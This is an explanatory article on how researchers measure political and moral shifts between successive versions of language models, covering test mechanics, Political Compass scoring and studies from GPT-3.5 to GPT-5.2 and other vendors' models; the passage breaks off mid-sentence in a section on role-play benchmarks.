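# Political and moral shifts measured between versions of language models

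## How political and moral tests are given to language models

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text and continues the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. After this initial training, developers shape how the model answers, including how polite it is, what it declines to do, and whether it takes sides on contested questions. This stage is called post-training.

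Since the end of 2022, researchers have given language models the questionnaires that political scientists and psychologists have long used to measure what people think. Most of these studies measure where a single model stands. A smaller group tests whether the answers change when a company replaces one version of its model with the next, and some of these report a move to the right or towards the centre. Here, "shift" means the difference between two versions' scores on the same test given in the same way. This is separate from either version's lean, since a model can be well to the left and still have moved right since the previous version.

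How much such a shift is worth depends on the mechanics of the tests, and those are less familiar than the headlines about them.

### Versions, snapshots and aliases

A version is a released edition of a model, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5.2. Companies often revise a version after its release, so anyone repeating a test needs a more exact identifier. A snapshot is a version frozen under a dated identifier. For example, gpt-4-0314 is GPT-4 as it stood in mid-March 2023. An alias is a fixed name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI recorded in its *Changelog* that it had updated the model behind chat-latest. A researcher who tests an alias in spring and again in autumn may test two different models without knowing it.

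A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic explains in *Model IDs and versioning* that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. The company changed its naming scheme between the two. A fixed snapshot's weights (the numbers that training produces) do not change, but Anthropic warns that the systems around them, including safety classifiers and the software that picks words, can change and occasionally alter the output slightly.

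Snapshots also become unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on September 13, 2024 and gpt-4-0314 on March 26, 2026, and it has scheduled the first GPT-5 snapshot to shut down on December 11, 2026. After a shutdown, outsiders can no longer question the model through OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models. A critic who suspects that the phrasing of the prompt produced a reported shift can then try other phrasings only on the newer model. Models with public weights, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, are the exception, because anyone can keep a copy.

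### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one from that distribution. If a model gives "Disagree" a probability of 60 percent and "Agree" 30 percent, it will answer "Disagree" about six times in ten, so its answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

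In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. Its answers were a 72.4 percent match with the Greens' positions, but only a 65.8 percent match when they entered the identical prompts a second time. The Greens came first both times, but a reader could mistake the 6.6-point difference for a change in the model.

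A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, repeated runs can give different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how rounding contributes to this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

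Researchers used to hold temperature constant routinely, but some newer models don't let them set it. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, report an error message when they try to set it for GPT-5. A study that compares an older version at temperature zero with one of these models changes both the version and the temperature.

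### One administration, step by step

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models between December 2023 and January 2024. Each model took every test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests.

A script assembles each prompt from a short neutral lead-in, one statement from the test, the list of allowed answers, and a closing line asking the model to choose one of them. Wording can change a score considerably, and a fixed lead-in and closing line might push every answer in the same direction, so Rozado drew them at random from sets of 18 and 28 phrasings, respectively. The script then sends the prompt in an empty chat. The model has no access to its earlier answers, so it cannot adjust later ones to match them, as a person taking the test might.

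A model's reply to a test item may be one word or a paragraph. Rozado used another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to match each reply to one of the allowed answers. When he rated a sample of 119 replies himself, his ratings agreed with those of gpt-3.5-turbo 93 percent of the time. About 33 percent of GPT-4's replies contained no usable answer, mostly because the model declined on the ground that it had no political preferences, while the rate for one Gemini model was below 1 percent. When a reply was unusable, the script resubmitted the item, up to ten times. If that failed, the script left the item blank, or entered a random answer on the three tests that do not accept blanks. This last step was needed for 105 of 96,240 items.

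GPT-4's score includes answers it gave only after declining at least once and being asked again. If a successor answers everything at the first request, the two scores reflect somewhat different behaviour, even though the script was the same.

Once every statement has an answer, the researcher scores the answers using the test's scoring rule, then repeats the whole procedure and averages the results. Many studies use a stricter format than Rozado's, called forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed options and may not explain, abstain or qualify.

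Researchers can also compute a model's score from its answer probabilities, without sampling any answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did this with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, whose weights are public. They stopped the model where its answer would begin, took the probabilities of the four answer labels, rescaled them to add up to one, and computed the average score they imply. This removes the random variation that comes from sampling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers grant only in part or not at all. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, could use a version of the method for xAI's models and some of OpenAI's. For the rest, he asked each question ten times and took the mean.

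### The Political Compass Test and its scoring

The most common test in this literature is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire available since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents answer each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. The test has no neutral option, so respondents with no opinion must still take a side.

The result is a pair of coordinates. The economic axis runs from -10 (left) to +10 (right), and the social axis runs from -10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). A score of (-5, -5) falls in the libertarian-left quadrant.

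The exact weights that turn answers into coordinates are proprietary. Researchers can type answers into the website and read off the result, but they cannot look up what any one answer contributes. Debevc and colleagues therefore rebuilt the scoring from outside. They generated 372 complete sets of random answers, submitted them to the site and recorded the coordinates that came back. Then they fitted a model in which each coordinate is a constant plus a sum, with one term per statement:

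C = b + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

Here aᵢ is the answer to statement i and wᵢ(aᵢ) is the number of points that answer adds or subtracts. The weights were fitted on 322 of the answer sets and tested on the other 50. The typical error was about 0.003 points on both axes. The reconstruction only approximates a hidden rule, but an error that small doesn't change how any of the results should be read.

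Of the 62 statements, 18 count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one, and none counts towards both. The remaining statement, about restricting monopolies by "predator multinationals", counts for nothing. The researchers confirmed this by hand: whichever option they picked for it, the coordinates on the official site stayed the same. (An earlier reconstruction by another group arrived at 17 and 45, so the count is not quite settled.)

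Both axes are 20 points wide, but the economic axis has 18 statements and the social axis has 43, so each economic statement counts for more. Changing an answer from one outer option to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. These averages fit the width of the axes, since 18 times 1.11 and 43 times 0.47 are both about 20. Reversing three economic answers this way moves the economic coordinate by about 3.3 points, and an equal shift on the social axis takes about seven reversals.

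The economic score is less stable than the social score. Debevc and colleagues calculate that if a respondent answered at random, the variance would be 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.2 points. No capable model answers at random, so these figures are not error bars for GPT or Claude. They do mean that the same amount of inconsistency in a model's answers moves the economic score more, and the economic axis is the one most people have in mind when they talk about left and right.

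Because the score is a plain sum, averaging the answers across runs and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each run and then averaging the scores. Averaging also hides a lot of the variation between runs, which matters most near the middle of the chart.

A score near zero can come from centrist answers, from strong answers that point in opposite directions, or from random guessing, which gives zero on average. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, a Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, scored near the origin. Yet its most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options on 79 percent of the economic statements, so most of its economic answers were not moderate. Its answers pointed left on 50 percent of these statements, the rate expected by chance, compared with 71 percent for the largest Gemma 3. This suggests that the small model was barely responding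 to the content of the statements.

Capable models can also score as moderate because their liberal and conservative replies cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measures lean in ordinary political conversations. Three AI judges classify each reply, and the score is the percentage judged liberal minus the percentage judged conservative. Grok's score was moderate, with conservative replies on security and national strength offsetting liberal ones on social justice.

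A model that picks options by position can score away from zero even if it has no political leaning. With the options in their standard order, a model that always chose the first one, "strongly disagree", would score about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is noticeably authoritarian. The effect cancels out on the economic axis because agreement counts as left on nine statements and as right on the other nine. It doesn't cancel out on the social axis, where the statements split 12 to 31. Debevc and colleagues controlled for this by reversing the order of the options and of their labels and averaging over all four combinations, but many studies have no such control.

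The questionnaire's zero point is not based on the average opinion of any public. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, nobody has substantially revised the statements since 2001, although opinion on some of the issues has moved a long way since then and differs between countries. When a newer version of a model scores closer to zero, it has moved towards the middle of a scale from 2001, but the test cannot show whether it has moved towards what voters now think.

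### Moral questionnaires, value surveys and dilemmas

Other tests focus on right and wrong more than on politics. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a psychological theory that Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek developed. According to the theory, people's moral intuitions rest on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they judge whether something is wrong.

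Kirgis summarises a 2009 finding by Graham, Haidt and Nosek that American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five moral foundations. A model that rates cruelty as grave but disloyalty or disobedience as minor therefore resembles a liberal respondent in this respect.

Kirgis used a related instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which presents short scenes instead of abstract considerations. In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Each of the 116 scenes mainly concerns one moral foundation or, for comparison, only a breach of convention. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes, so Kirgis could subtract the average human rating from the model's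 and average the differences within each foundation.

Inferring politics from moral foundations is less reliable for models than for people. Under the theory, care and fairness should rise and fall together. Among the models, Kirgis found no strong correlation between them, but strong correlations between care and both sanctity and authority, which the theory puts in the other group. He suspects that developers' efforts to prevent harmful output raise concern for care generally. Loyalty, authority and sanctity did correlate with one another, as expected. A change on one of these scales between two versions is therefore a moral shift, and calling it political requires further argument.

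Value surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with those of a large human population. The best known is the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in waves since 1981 and which now covers most of the world's population. It asks representative samples in each country about religion, family, work, democracy and other topics, often on scales from 1 to 10. A researcher can ask a model the same questions and see which country's or group's average is closest to its answers. The survey doesn't produce a single left-right score unless the researcher constructs one.

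*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) used the European Social Survey to check ChatGPT's description of its own politics. ChatGPT first placed itself on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), then answered 16 questions on the environment, civil rights, inequality and the size of government. Judging by how people who had given similar answers placed themselves, ChatGPT was further left than it had said. This result is a good reason not to rely on self-placement to detect shifts between versions, even though asking each new version where it stands would be the easiest method.

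The Moral Machine began as a website where MIT researchers collected some 40 million decisions about an imaginary self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each dilemma the car will kill one of two groups, and the respondent chooses which to spare. The groups vary at random in characteristics such as age, sex, number, social status and whether they are crossing legally. Because they usually differ in several ways at once, it is hard to tell from a single choice which difference drove it. Over thousands of dilemmas, however, the other differences balance out, so the effect of each one can be estimated.

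That makes it possible to compute an effect score for each characteristic, the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the probability that a group is spared when it has the characteristic, minus the probability when it has the opposite one, averaged over everything else:

AMCE(young) = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

If a model saves the younger group in 80 percent of the dilemmas that set young against old, its AMCE for age is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Zero means age makes no difference, and a negative score means the model saves the old more often. The AMCE measures preference among victims and has no left or right end, so a large change between versions may not indicate a political shift.

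### The starting point in 2023

Studies from early 2023 placed ChatGPT in the libertarian-left quadrant of the political compass, and later work measures shifts from there. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) lists early scores of roughly (-7, -5) from Hartmann and colleagues and roughly (-5, -5) from a separate test by Rozado. Both were forced-choice tests of GPT-3.5.

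The two results fall in the same quadrant but differ by about two points on the economic axis, the same difference that reversing the answers to two economic statements would make. Hartmann and colleagues typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website, while Rozado tested a related model, text-davinci-003, with a different instruction. The gap could come from the model, the wording or chance. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, so nobody can rerun the test on it through the API to find out.

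## The case that newer versions have moved to the right

The early scores for ChatGPT show little about what OpenAI changed between versions. Several research groups have since asked successive model versions the same questions, and four of their studies report that newer versions answer further to the right. Three of the four tested only OpenAI's models.

### How far GPT-4 stood from GPT-3.5

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) made the most fully documented comparison in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* They had gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314 each complete the Political Compass Test 100 times through OpenAI's API, in a forced-choice format.

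GPT-3.5 averaged -6.59 on the economic axis and -6.07 on the social axis, while GPT-4 averaged -5.40 and about -4.73. GPT-4 was 1.19 points further right on economics and 1.34 points closer to the authoritarian end on social questions. Its scores also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 0.78 to 0.43 on the economic axis and from 0.73 to 0.34 on the social one.

Under the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, a model could produce the whole shift by completely reversing its answers to about one economic statement and three social ones, or by changing more answers by smaller amounts.

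To find out whether chance could explain the gap, Weber and colleagues used the Brunner-Munzel test, which looks only at which of two scores is higher and ignores by how much. Pick one GPT-3.5 run and one GPT-4 run at random, and call their scores X and Y. If the versions do not differ, each should come out higher equally often, and this is the hypothesis that the test tries to reject:

P(X > Y) = P(X < Y)

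The size of the effect is the probability that the GPT-4 run has the higher score, with ties counted as half:

θ = P(X < Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

A θ of 0.5 means no difference, and a θ of 1 means that every GPT-4 run scored above every GPT-3.5 run. Suppose three runs of an older version scored -7, -6.5 and -5, and three runs of a newer one scored -6, -5.5 and -4.8. The newer version scored higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so θ is 7/9, or 0.78. With 100 runs of each version, there are 10,000 pairs. The test checks whether θ is further from 0.5 than sampling error would allow. It does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or that both versions vary equally. This suits the data, because GPT-3.5's scores varied about twice as much as GPT-4's.

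Weber and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 run lands to the right of a GPT-3.5 run on the economic axis about 91 times in 100 (θ = 0.914, confidence interval 0.871 to 0.956). On the social axis, they estimated θ at 0.949 (confidence interval 0.918 to 0.981). If there were no real difference between the versions, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Yet the same paper describes GPT-4's biases as only negligibly less pronounced. Both statements can be true because θ depends on the gap relative to the scatter between runs. The scatter was small, so a gap of 1.2 points separated the two sets of runs almost completely. But 1.2 points is 6 percent of the 20-point axis, and both versions sit well inside the libertarian-left quadrant. The gap is also smaller than the one between the early economic scores from Hartmann and colleagues and from Rozado. The 100 runs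 also repeat a single set of instructions, so they give a very precise average for each version under those instructions but don't show how other phrasings would affect it.

Weber and colleagues also asked both versions to answer as someone from each corner of the compass, with 100 runs per role. The average scores were as follows.

| Assigned role | GPT-3.5 (economic, social) | GPT-4 (economic, social) |
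|---|---|---|
| None | -6.59, -6.07 | -5.40, -4.74 |
| Libertarian-left | -6.34, -6.47 | -6.11, -5.51 |
| Authoritarian-left | -7.10, -2.95 | -6.37, 2.21 |
| Libertarian-right | 2.06, 1.88 | 1.78, -3.02 |
| Authoritarian-right | 2.80, 3.84 | 3.06, 4.86 |

GPT-4 reached the assigned quadrant in all four roles. GPT-3.5 came out libertarian when told to be authoritarian-left, and authoritarian when told to be libertarian-right.

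Tests in which the models played a left libertarian give some support to the claim that GPT-4 moved right on economics. With no role, GPT-3.5's economic score was about as far left as when it played a left libertarian, while GPT-4's was 0.7 points to the right of its score in that role. The two versions' economic scores in the role were close, and a Brunner-Munzel test found no significant difference. GPT-4 could therefore still give economic answers about as far left as GPT-3.5's, but it no longer did so by default. If GPT-4 had become milder in all its answers, its economic score in the role should have moved toward the center too. The argument is weaker on the social axis, where GPT-4's left-libertarian score did move toward the center by about one point.

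A second questionnaire in the same study, the Big Five personality test, gives weak evidence of a shift to the right. Openness fell from about 85 percent in GPT-3.5 to 75 percent in GPT-4, and agreeableness fell by a similar amount. In people, both traits are associated with progressive views, but only weakly. Weber and colleagues cite a survey of more than 12,000 people in which the correlation for agreeableness was 0.02. GPT-4 also avoided the strongest options on both questionnaires, which alone would lower any score that started high.

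The two snapshots are both from March 2023, about two weeks apart. GPT-4 was newer in that it belonged to the next generation, so the comparison shows differences between two products but very little about change over time.

### Later versions of the same models

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning right"?*, looked at change over time more directly by giving the Political Compass Test to earlier and later versions of GPT-3.5 and comparing the results, then doing the same for GPT-4. A difference between two versions of the same model is less likely to come from greater ability, for instance in understanding the statements, than a difference between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4.

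Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that the researchers worked in developer mode and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones. They left the model's randomness at its default so that the answers would vary as much as they do for ordinary users, and they submitted the prompts from three accounts in case the model's answers depended on the user.

The models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, but later versions scored further right. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, the shift was statistically significant on both economic and social questions, and GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4. As with Weber and colleagues' result, a statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance but may still be small.

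This finding and the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the main evidence for a rightward shift. OpenAI's models appear to have moved to the right both when the company released a new generation and when it updated an existing one.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, carried the comparison forward to more recent models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and built the study around a framework that other researchers can reuse. It has five parts:

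1. The researcher tests each version through a dated snapshot.
2. Each version answers questionnaires made up of position statements, through multiple prompts.
3. A statistical evaluation estimates how biased each version is in absolute terms and, separately, how far the versions have drifted from one another.
4. The researcher correlates results across questionnaires, for example political scores with personality scores, to find biases that vary independently.
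5. The researcher assigns the model different roles and checks how strongly the results depend on such instructions.

Across 4,000 generated answers, Aksoy and colleagues found clear political shifts between versions, with the newer models appearing less left-leaning. The newer models still mimicked progressive personality profiles and still showed biases. The 4,000 answers are probably completed questionnaires rather than replies to single statements. In an earlier study, Weber and colleagues ran each of two questionnaires 100 times under each of five role settings, which makes 1,000 per model, or 4,000 for four models. If the new study kept that plan, 400 of the 4,000 are political tests taken without an assigned role, and only those measure whether the models' default politics shifted.

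Descriptions of the finding differ in strength. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, the lay summary in Statistics Views, describes newer versions as "less strongly aligned with left-leaning positions". RC Trust (2026), a research centre in Germany's Ruhr region with one of the study's authors as a founding member, writes more cautiously that "some newer versions" appear "somewhat less strongly aligned" with certain positions. That wording allows for the possibility that the models did not move to the right with every release.

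This study is also not fully independent of the first. The 2026 paper has five authors, including all four from the 2024 paper, and it again starts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It is best read as an extension of the earlier comparison to two more models, so its agreement with the earlier result on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should not count as a second confirmation.

In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, an outside group (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave three of the same four models the Political Compass Test in English and Spanish and found a different pattern. In English, the average economic score moved right from -2.77 for GPT-3.5 to -1.86 for GPT-4o, then left to -3.65 for GPT-5.2, the furthest left of the three. On the social axis, each version was more libertarian than the last, at -4.15, -4.57 and -5.20. GPT-5.2 was also the furthest left in Spanish.

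Each of these averages pools one neutral persona with five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist or libertarian, so it reflects how a model plays political roles as well as its default position. In the scores from Weber and colleagues, the economic gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 1.19 points without an assigned role but about 0.4 when averaged over all five rows of the table above, because the two versions differ much less in most of the assigned roles. Pooling could in principle also reverse a shift. Levy Yeyati and colleagues have therefore not refuted the finding on GPT-5.2, but their results make it hard to treat the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 as settled.

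### Questions about policy, asked every week

The studies described so far all use questionnaires and OpenAI models. For *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues instead wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on real changes in regulation, and put them to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. These questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot than the statements in a political test are. The study focuses on political information on which several views exist, such as the effect of tariffs on the economy.

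The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted increasingly to the right. The drift was small overall but larger for certain topics and models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version. The answers also became more hedged over the weeks.

The study by Nogueira and colleagues is the broadest support for the claim that newer versions have moved to the right, since it covers three companies and does not depend on the Political Compass Test or its hidden scoring weights. Its weekly tests also show when a shift happened, which testing two versions once each cannot do. They can distinguish a jump in the week of a release from a slow drift under a version that supposedly has not changed, and Nogueira and colleagues often found shifts at releases.

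The hedging makes the results harder to interpret. If a model used to favour a regulation and now sets out the arguments on both sides, its answer has moved from the left towards the middle, and a left-right score records a shift to the right even if the model has not adopted any conservative position. Another drawback of questions taken from real regulation is that a newer version may have learned from later news how a policy turned out, so its answer could change because it has new information.

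A shift that coincides with a release may also be unrelated to the new version. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each time, they rated the long-term effect of 40 actions by the last four US administrations on a scale from -5 to +5. On five of the seven days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the existing model, Claude Opus 5, gave noticeably more neutral ratings. At one of its two effort settings, its ratings on those days were an average of 2.04 points from zero, compared with 2.80 on the other days before the release. The episode ended the day Opus 5.5 was released, although Vasilyev was still testing Opus 5 and Anthropic's published system prompt for that model did not change during the period.

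Opus 5 usually rated the actions of Obama and Biden as beneficial on average and those of both Trump administrations as harmful. When all of these ratings move towards zero, a left-right index built from them moves right. A weekly study that sampled the model on one of those five days would have recorded a rightward shift close to a release, even though the model had kept its name and was about to return to its earlier answers. This does not undermine 36 weeks of readings, in which a temporary change should show up as a blip. But the new version is the likely cause only if shifts coincide with several releases and the new level persists.

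Markus Pauly, a statistician at TU Dortmund University, co-wrote *Changing Tunes* and both of the studies that began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Changing Tunes* still counts as separate evidence because its method and models are different enough, but only Liu, Panwang and Gu found a rightward shift without him.

### Moving right and crossing the centre

None of these studies found that a model had become right-wing. GPT-4's economic score of -5.40 is more than halfway from the centre to the left edge of the compass, and it is about four and a half times as far from the centre as it is from GPT-3.5's score. Liu, Panwang and Gu also found that the later versions they tested were still in the libertarian-left quadrant. Desmarais reports this in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, though the headline mentions only the shift.

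*Changing Tunes* is different because its models gave broadly neutral answers to begin with. A model that starts near the middle could cross it by shifting only slightly. The paper describes the answers as generally neutral and the shifts as small, which fits a drift within the middle of the range better than a move from one political side to the other.

More recent evidence on where models stand politically is indirect. In Vasilyev's experiment, five configurations of models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral rated the consequences of four administrations' actions, and all five ranked the administrations in the same order. The average rating was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, -0.67 for those of Trump's first term and -2.95 for those of his second. Rating consequences is different from stating a political preference, and the ratings could simply be correct. Still, chatbots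 that had moved right of center would be unlikely to produce this ranking.

The distinction also affects what to call the shift. When a model starts on the left, a move to the right is also a move towards the centre, so researchers would need a model that starts on the right to separate the two. If its newer versions moved left, the common tendency would be towards the centre, whereas a move further right would suggest a tendency to the right. Weber and colleagues framed their question in terms of the centre, asking whether OpenAI had managed to reduce GPT-4's biases, and "less biased" describes their result at least as well as "more right-wing".

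### What could have caused the shift

According to Gizmodo, Liu, Panwang and Gu suggest several causes, including differences in the training data, changes to the filters that moderate political topics, and emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from training without anyone intending them. Another suggestion is that the models adapt to their users. Desmarais adds that polarising events such as the war between Russia and Ukraine could change what people ask and therefore how the models respond.

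The study's design gives little basis for choosing between these explanations. OpenAI does not disclose the details of its training data or how it calibrates its filters, so a researcher who sees only the answers cannot trace a changed score to either. Emergent behaviour is even harder to test, because it covers whatever remains after every known cause has been ruled out.

If interactions with users contributed to the shift, the more heavily used model should have shifted more. GPT-3.5 had more frequent user interactions than GPT-4, and it did shift more. But this is a single comparison between two models that also differed in size, training and price. Because a snapshot's weights are fixed, user feedback can affect the answers only if the developer uses it to train a later version, so it is part of the training data and not a separate cause. Hedrih quotes the authors as saying that they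 controlled for user interaction and that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". Sending prompts from three accounts can show whether the model answers different users differently, but not what users contributed to the training of the next version. Without access to the datasets, the authors could not rule out the training data as a cause.

Gizmodo describes the technology industry's embrace of Donald Trump as another tempting explanation for the shift, but reports that the researchers considered technical factors more likely. The dates nearly rule out the political explanation for the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since both snapshots existed by March 2023, well before Trump returned to office. The dates don't help determine whether politics explains the shift during the 36 weeks covered by *Changing Tunes*.

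Developers may also have moved the models on purpose. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than the company's earlier models on an internal measure. If a company succeeds in training a left-leaning model to be more even-handed, outside tests should show it moving right. This simple explanation may well be correct for the newest versions, but none of the four studies can confirm it, because a side effect of something else could produce the same scores.

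*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, two generations of Google's open-weight model, at the same size of 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 adapted its answers more to a user's stated ideology. The paper calls the comparison descriptive because the two generations differ at several stages of training, any of which could be responsible for the change in answers. It proposes comparing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during a single training process. If the answers change between two neighbouring checkpoints, the training between them must be the cause.

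*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked whether a model's answers on contested topics were supportive, opposed or neutral during post-training on examples that favoured one side. When the examples favoured opposition to abortion, a training method called direct preference optimisation raised the share of opposing answers by 68 percentage points, while a related method, SimPO, raised it by only 7. Post-training alone can therefore move a model's stance a long way, and how far depends on the method as well as the examples. Outsiders could run the same kind of test on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 only if OpenAI released the models' checkpoints.

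## The case that there is no common direction

The evidence for a rightward shift comes mostly from OpenAI's models, and there are two reasons to doubt that it holds for language models in general. Most recent models still lean left when outsiders test them, more than three years after the first such results for ChatGPT. Models from different companies also answer political questions quite differently, at least partly because their developers wanted them to. On this view, whether a new version moves right, moves left or stays where it was depends on its developer's choices, not on its being newer.

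### The Washington Post test

The best-known recent evidence that the left lean persists is a test of six models that the Washington Post published on June 24, 2026. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, researchers designed the questions to gauge how chatbots respond to hot-button issues. The topics included affirmative action, birthright citizenship, the death penalty and health care, according to 민 (2026), *챗GPT·클로드 진보 성향… 제미나이는 중립적*. The Post asked each question five times and switched off personalisation so past chats could not influence the answers. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a question, the Post told the models to answer in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level. It then sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

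Most of the resulting shares come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and 민. The last column below is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Balance (points to the left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
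| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so half the time.

The test was small. 민 puts the number of questions at 20, but *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay that reports a rerun of the test, mentions 180 labels for the six models, or 30 each. With 30 questions, each is worth 3.3 points, and Claude and Grok differ by only one question in the left-only column. They differ much more in the other columns. Claude never argued only for the right, whereas Grok did so on a third of the questions, including those on trans rights, where its answer matched Elon Musk's public position. Grok's left-only and right-only answers nearly cancelled out, so its balance is the same as that of Gemini,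 which presented both sides almost every time.

In October 2025, well before the Post's test, OpenAI argued that existing benchmarks often rely on multiple-choice questions and cover only a small part of everyday use. The Post did not use multiple choice, but few people ask a chatbot for a 30-word verdict on health care, and a model limited to that length may leave out the second side of the argument to fit.

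The rerun tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by removing the Post's conditions one after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the Post's system prompt | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
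| No system prompt, live debates only | 15.8% | 0% |

"Live debates" are questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule removed items such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a model that argues against conquest isn't showing a left-wing bias. The last row uses 95 answers per model, covering 19 of the 30 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the answers in the rerun. Its labels matched the Post's own in 178 of 180 cases, so a more lenient judge does not explain the drop.

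GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the rerun, though less than before, while most of Claude Opus 4.8's left lean depended on the Post's instructions. On the live debates, AI judges using a finer scale rated 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5 percent solidly left. They rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8 percent centre-left. The judges were newer models from the same two companies, which is a weakness, although a person checked samples of the basic labels by hand.

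The measured direction of a shift also depends on how researchers define left and right. The essay points out that Republican positions on tariffs, birthright citizenship and the annexation of Greenland have changed a great deal since ChatGPT came out. Many Republicans opposed tariffs in 2023, but a model that gives the same answer in 2026 counts as left-leaning. If researchers define left and right by where the parties stand on the day of the test, an unchanged model can appear to drift left, and one that has moved slightly right can appear not to have moved.

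### Role-play and model size

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, looked for political values in how models behave under pressure. They put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue, the cameras issue the character a warning for a minor infraction, and finally the police interrogate the character after the system flags them falsely. At each stage, the model must describe its thoughts and choose what to do.

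Three judge models rate every reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits, of which five count as liberal (egalitarianism, for example) and five as conservative (such as attachment to tradition). The overall score is

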